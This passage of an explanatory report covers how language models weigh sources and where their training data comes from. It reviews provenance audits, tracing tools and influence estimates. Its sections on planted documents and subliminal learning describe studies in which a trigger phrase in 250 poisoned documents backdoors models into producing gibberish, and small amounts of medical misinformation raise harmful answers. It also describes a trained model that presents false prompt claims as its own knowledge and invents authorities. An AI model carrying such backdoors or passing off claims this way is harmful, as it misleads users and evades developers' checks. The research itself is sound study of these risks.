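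The model was very small and hadn't learned the meaning of words like "not", so the 1% figure is weak evidence about larger models. Fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents is much more successful at getting a model to apply a new claim in other tasks. When the claim is in the prompt, the model can also reason about its consequences while answering, but it still has to decide how far to trust the claim.

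### When sources in the prompt disagree

Schuster and colleagues tested how the type and number of conflicting sources in a prompt affect 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, and attributed the tables to invented sources. Because all of these were invented, the models couldn't rely on stored knowledge of them.

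The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. This ranking is reasonable when nothing else is known about the sources, though a particular agency may have a reason to mislead. The models were bad at counting sources. Every model preferred a social media user's table to the government's when the user's table appeared twice, but the models stayed with the government when one table carried the names of two users who agreed. A Bayesian would have done the reverse, because copies add no evidence.

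Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but often not enough. Combining a prompt about credibility with fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answer with and without repetition reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The test forced the models to choose an option without reasoning first, and models that can compare the tables step by step might do better. But when Schuster and colleagues allowed the answer "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, even when neither table had a source.

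Models that reason can also overlook problems they are able to notice. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others and supported its estimate with statistics that were sometimes impossible. In one case, it claimed to have studied 2,400 customers and narrowed the figure to a range 0.06 percentage points wide. With a sample of that size and a figure near 75%, the range should be about 3.5 points wide.

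Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 identified the flaw every time they reviewed this claim on its own, and the two open-weight models did so at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the impossible statistics still influenced the models' estimates. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate from 0, if it matched the other sources, to 1, if it matched the dissenter. Across all three subjects, Opus scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across all the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Sonnet questioned the narrow range in 29% of its written reasoning about customers, but endorsed the source anyway in about half of those cases.

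Some of the effect in the other two subjects may reflect an inability to recognize the flaws. Most models missed one of them, a p-value too small for the test that supposedly produced it, even when they reviewed it alone. Scientific-sounding language was not enough on its own, since the models gave little weight to sources that used technical jargon from the wrong field. They seem to have responded to signs of a sound method without checking whether the numbers were consistent with it.

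Prompts that asked for such checks mostly made the models rate valid statistics lower too. When the prompt listed the exact checks to make, Opus's score fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones. Opus distinguished the two somewhat better, but it also underrated good evidence. The other models improved less or not at all.

### Accepting a statement and believing it

A model can use a source's statement in the prompt as a premise for one conversation while its stored beliefs stay the same. Similarly, a lawyer may base every argument in a trial on her client's innocence without believing in it.

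*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers a way to detect this. The researchers put a false statement in a marked block at the start of the prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They gave the model tasks that depended on it, such as planning a trip to Canada's capital. When the original model, Qwen3-8B, went along with the statement, it nearly always mentioned that it came from the prompt. The researchers therefore counted a response as showing belief only if it used the statement without citing the prompt in either the answer or the written reasoning.

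By this measure, the original model believed the statement in 9% of its responses to simple questions. The figure rose after training on documents that each followed a marked statement, to 65% with 100 different statements and 86% with 10,000. The training did not include the test statements. The trained model presented them as its own knowledge, sometimes inventing authorities to support them or dismissing the truth as outdated. It still cited the prompt more often for events after its original training text ended, about which it had no stored information.

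A model could stop citing the prompt without coming to believe its contents. The researchers recognise this problem, especially for a version they rewarded for leaving the source out, so they also estimated which words the model's intermediate states made more likely. In the original model, a false statement in the prompt made words such as "false" and "incorrect" more likely. In the trained model, it did so no more than a true statement did, which suggests that the trained model had stopped representing the statement as false.

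Even this belief depended on the prompt. The researchers chose a training setting at which the model returned to its original answers once they removed the marked block. Whether the model believed the statement therefore depends on whether we attribute beliefs to the model during a conversation or to its weights. Within the conversation, the model used the statement across tasks as if it were true. Its weights stored only a disposition to treat whatever appeared in the block as true, not a lasting belief that New York is the capital of Canada.

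For a model that has to weigh evidence, the original behaviour is usually better. Suppose a user pastes in a page that dates the Alden collapse to 1913 and asks for a speech about it. A model that writes "according to the page you supplied" has done the task and reported the date without asserting it. If the user later pastes in the inquest, the model can compare the two sources. A model that has accepted 1913 as fact may dismiss the inquest as a mistake.

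## What is known about the origin of real training data

A model's output can attribute a date to a page in its prompt because the prompt contains the page. To attribute something learned in training, the model or the people who build or use it would need a record of where the training text came from. For most commercial models, outsiders can't see the training text, let alone a record of its origin. Outsiders learn about training data largely from openly shared datasets and from a few models whose developers publish all their data.

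### Audits of training datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, investigates where public datasets come from. In its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), the group traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets from 44 popular collections, looking for the original source of each dataset's text, its creators, its licence and its date. More than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence on GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers share code, models and data. After the researchers searched papers and project pages by hand, about 30% still had none. Of the Hugging Face licences they checked, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the licence the dataset's author had chosen, often making the dataset look freer to use than it was.

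A licence sets out who may use a text, which doesn't tell us whether the text is true. But licences have legal consequences, so people have more reason to record them than to record a passage's author or date. If even the licences are usually missing or wrong, the other records are unlikely to be better. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues think dataset makers have little incentive to name their sources, because attributing thousands of them takes a lot of work and copyright scrutiny is growing. Even a correct entry can be imprecise. The audit's date for a dataset is when its creators published it, so the text can't be newer than that but may be decades older.

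*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a later audit by the same initiative, traced 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations back to their original sources, sometimes through a chain of repositories, websites and papers. Measured in tokens, only 21% of the text had a licence that restricted commercial use, but 99.8% carried such a restriction from at least one of its sources. Often this was because a model from OpenAI or another company had generated part of the text under terms that the dataset's own licence didn't mention.

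Records of a dataset's origin become less complete as the dataset is used to train models and the models are built into applications. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected 152,246 models from Hugging Face, nearly all of which at least one user had marked as a favourite. They could link only 39,942 of the models, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed for earlier models on which these were built. Among models trained on permissively licensed datasets that came with a proper notice naming the rights holder, only 28% kept the notice. Only 6% of applications kept the equivalent notice from a model.

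Some dataset creators record the origin of their data incorrectly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports two datasets whose creators described the data's origin differently in the abstract and methods section of their paper.

The most useful thing to know about two datasets as evidence may be whether they share a source, because copies of a single report can be mistaken for independent reports. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for shared sources among 83 influential fine-tuning datasets. They had language models read the papers, blogs and project pages about each dataset, identify the earlier datasets its makers had used, and then repeat the process for those. People reviewed the links the models were least confident about. The 83 datasets led back to a network of 430, with 971 links between them.

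Some of these datasets contained the same material several times without any sign that their makers knew. In open-instruct-v1, 46% of the examples were redundant because an older dataset had entered it by more than one route. Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its makers had used datasets that already included parts of the test, though they had never added the test itself. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore do well on Omni-Math by remembering answers, so its score is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

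These figures probably understate the problem. Li and colleagues counted only exact matches as redundant, so they missed reworded copies. They could also find a link only if somebody had documented it. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which uses a similar method, notes that this documentation is typically scattered across papers, repositories and blogs, and rarely in a standard form.

### From a web page to a training example

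Suppose a local history website has a page about the Alden bridge. The page gives its author's name and a date, links to a newspaper article, and ends with a note: "An earlier version of this page gave the year of the collapse as 1913." A program that prepares training data extracts the main text and drops the rest. This may remove the author's name and the date, because many websites display them outside the main text. It also removes the link along with the page's markup, and the link may have been the only sign that the author took her account from the newspaper. If the newspaper article is also in the corpus, the two texts now look like separate reports.

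Corrections also get lost. A crawler, the program that collects web pages, copies a page as it is on a particular day. If it visited before the historian corrected the year, the corpus still contains 1913 after she has changed the page. Newspapers often publish a correction as a separate item, such as "Our report on Tuesday gave the wrong year for the Alden collapse." A filter may discard the correction because it is short, and if both items are kept, nothing in a shuffled corpus connects the correction to the report.

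The Allen Institute for AI keeps the web address of most pages in the pretraining data of its OLMo models, so a person can visit the page to see who wrote it and read any correction. The model trains on the text without the address. Developers and the public therefore have access to more information than the model does about where its beliefs came from, if they know which page to check.

### Matching an answer to the training text

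One way to look for the source of a model's answer is to search the training data for the answer's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for three OLMo models. For the largest, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, leaving out any stretch that is part of a longer match. It keeps the matches least likely to occur by chance, because they are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the whole answer. The search is fast because the developers sorted the corpus in advance, so the program can look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a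 dictionary.

In one example, an OLMo model generates the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool highlights this phrase and shows documents that contain it, usually with the address of the original page. The user can open the page and judge whether it is reliable.

However, a match shows only that a document contains similar text. If a model answers "The Alden bridge collapsed in 1911 after a flood," OLMoTrace might find "collapsed in 1911 after a flood" on a page about a different bridge. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3, the top document scored 1.82 on average. Even a relevant match doesn't show where the model learned the fact. It may have learned the date from a paraphrase or a page in another language, which a search for exact words can't find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated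 Code Snippets* (2026) tested this weakness on computer code. When variables had been renamed, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at finding the true source of longer passages, because each new name broke the match.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents the tool finds as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A user who reads a good source among them gains evidence herself, but this doesn't show that the model had any, because it could have given the same answer by guessing.

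### Estimating which examples influenced an answer

Another approach looks for causes directly. Training on an example z moves the weights in the direction that makes z more probable. Call this direction g(z), and let g(a) be the direction that would make an answer a more probable. If training takes a small step of size η on z, then

change in log P(a) ≈ η × ( g(a) · g(z) ).

The product in brackets is positive when the two directions roughly agree, so training on z makes the answer more likely, and negative when they oppose each other. Influence functions, the classic method of this type, use such directions to estimate, without retraining the model, how the answer would have changed if z had not been in the training data. The answer still has to be compared with every training example. Liu and colleagues say this takes too much computation for trillions of tokens, so they search for matching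 words instead.

*TRAK* (2023), which presents a method meant for larger models, describes a test of whether such estimates can trace facts. Researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of short abstracts and pick out the facts it gets right only after this training. A method passes if it finds the abstracts that state each of these facts. But an abstract can state a fact without having taught it to the model, and the model may have learned part of the fact from text that never states it outright. The test therefore measures how well a method finds relevant text, although the method is meant to find influential text. To check influence, researchers would have to retrain the model without those examples and see whether its answer changes.

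Even that check can mislead when many pages state the same fact. Suppose fifty pages give the year of the Alden collapse, and any ten of them would have been enough for the model to learn it. Removing one page would make no difference, so an accurate estimate of any single page's influence would be close to zero. To measure their combined influence, the researchers would have to remove the pages as a group, and they would first need to know which pages give the year.

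A training example can also influence a belief without being a ground for it. A list of railway accidents that doesn't mention Alden could make the answer "1911" more likely by teaching the model to answer such questions with a year. A forged inquest can influence a model as much as a genuine one. The informed and the deceived Alden models would have the same matches and the same influence scores.

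### Planted documents

An attacker can add documents to a corpus when nobody knows who wrote its text. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training data included documents that trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

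The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, but this didn't dilute the effect. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment with a different trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

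The study planted a behaviour rather than a false belief. Nothing else in the corpus contained the trigger phrase, so the models had no training examples of a different response to it. Thousands of pages would contradict a false claim about the boiling point of ethanol, but there might be none that contradict a false claim about why the Alden bridge fell, and in that respect the bridge claim is more like the trigger. It is reasonable to expect obscure claims to be easier to plant than familiar ones, but Souly and colleagues didn't test this.

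*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a study by Alber and colleagues, who added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so developers who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

Alber and colleagues also tried to catch the harmful answers by comparing them with a structured database of medical knowledge. This check caught 92% of the harmful answers, and 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful. It required no information about who wrote the training text. So people can correct some of the errors that come from text of unknown origin if a good independent record of the subject exists. Such records exist for medicine, but probably not for the history of minor railway bridges.

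### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning cast doubt on an assumption behind both the database check and ordinary filtering, which is that harmful training data contains something recognisably harmful. In these experiments, a model takes on another model's trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining output, without telling it anything about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

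Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student were copies of the same model, but generally not when they were different models. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move it closer to the other in general. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the models need to have in common. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model with no added preference.

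| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median rise in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

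The effect is a rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. It can occur when the student and teacher don't share an origin, but it is then usually much weaker. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much fine-tuning that the student had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instruction as in fine-tuning, but in only 13% without the instruction. They didn't find the effect in Llama 3.1. But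 Tang and colleagues produced it in a small Pythia model by adjusting all the weights, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal states. The effect is evidently not just a product of LoRA, though it may be as sensitive to circumstances as Nief and colleagues say.

In some models, the signal is simple. Tang and colleagues measured how often the teacher's lists began with each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. An inspector could notice that one number was unusually common, but could not tell from this that the teacher liked elephants.

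Rewriting the data doesn't reliably remove the signal either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models often still acquired the trait from paraphrased data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which ordinary prose, unlike numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures.

Someone who wants to know what such data might pass on should therefore find out which model produced it, but testing that model may not be enough. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using documents about how much people love bears. When they moved the relevant sentences from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher's own preference stayed about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it. They concluded that predicting what a teacher would pass on also requires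 looking at the teacher's training data. Most records don't go back that far.

Nearly all these experiments concern simple preferences, such as a preference for bears, rather than beliefs about the world. If a factual belief could spread in the same way, the numbers the student was trained on would cause the belief without being evidence for it, and nobody could discover this by reading them.

### Whether model-written text adds evidence

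Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In the fine-tuning datasets that Longpre, Singh and colleagues examined, the amount of such text rose from less than 0.1% of the amount from online encyclopedias in 2020 to 10% in 2024. Whether this text gives the new model any additional evidence depends on what evidence was available to the model that wrote it.

Let C be everything the old model learned from, and let Y be something it writes. Suppose it had no other contact with the world. Then, once C is fixed, the truth of a hypothesis h makes no further difference to what the model writes:

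P(Y | C, h) = P(Y | C, not-h).

The likelihood ratio is 1, so an ideal reasoner who already had C would learn nothing about h from Y. If the old model was trained on the Alden inquest and generates a thousand explanations of the collapse, they add no evidence for a new model that was also trained on the inquest. A new model that wasn't trained on it can learn from the explanations, but on average they provide no more evidence than the inquest would have.

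Real models fail to draw many conclusions that follow from what they have learned. If an older model writes out a correct proof or calculation, a new model trained on that text may learn a truth that it could have worked out but hadn't. Model-written text can also contain new information if the older model ran an experiment, searched the web or received documents from its users.

People can add information by choosing which of a model's outputs to keep. Suppose a model's explanations of accidents are right 60% of the time. An archivist checks them against original records and keeps 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 93% of the explanations she keeps are right, since 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04) ≈ 0.93. The improvement comes from the records she consulted. If another model that makes the same mistakes had done the checking, it would have kept many of the wrong explanations.

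To use any of this, a developer needs to know which model wrote a text and what happened to the text afterwards. Longpre, Singh and colleagues found that the most common entry for the generating model was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", listed for 15% of the model-written datasets they examined. OpenAI has used many different models in ChatGPT, so a developer can tell little from this entry about how reliable the text is or what the model that wrote it was trained on.

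### Disclosure rules

Few developers have had to reveal where their data came from, but the European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Under Article 53(1)(d), providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train them. They have to follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*, the template took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

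Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a study from Trinity College Dublin and the Mozilla Foundation, reports that an exhaustive search found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. The grace period for older models may partly explain the low number.

The summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A newspaper might learn from one that a developer probably used its articles. A summary is much less useful to an engineer deciding whether to believe a model's answer about the Alden bridge, because it describes a whole collection. Even if it named the archive that holds the inquest, it wouldn't connect the answer to the inquest, show that two accounts in the collection share a source, or record that a historian had since corrected one of them.

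A summary could still affect how far people should trust a model in general. If it showed that much of the training text on some subject came from other models, users would have reason to be more careful about that subject. The model could be more careful too, but only if its developers put the summary in its training data or prompt. Users and the model would both need records for individual documents to decide which answers to doubt, and the law doesn't require developers to publish those records.
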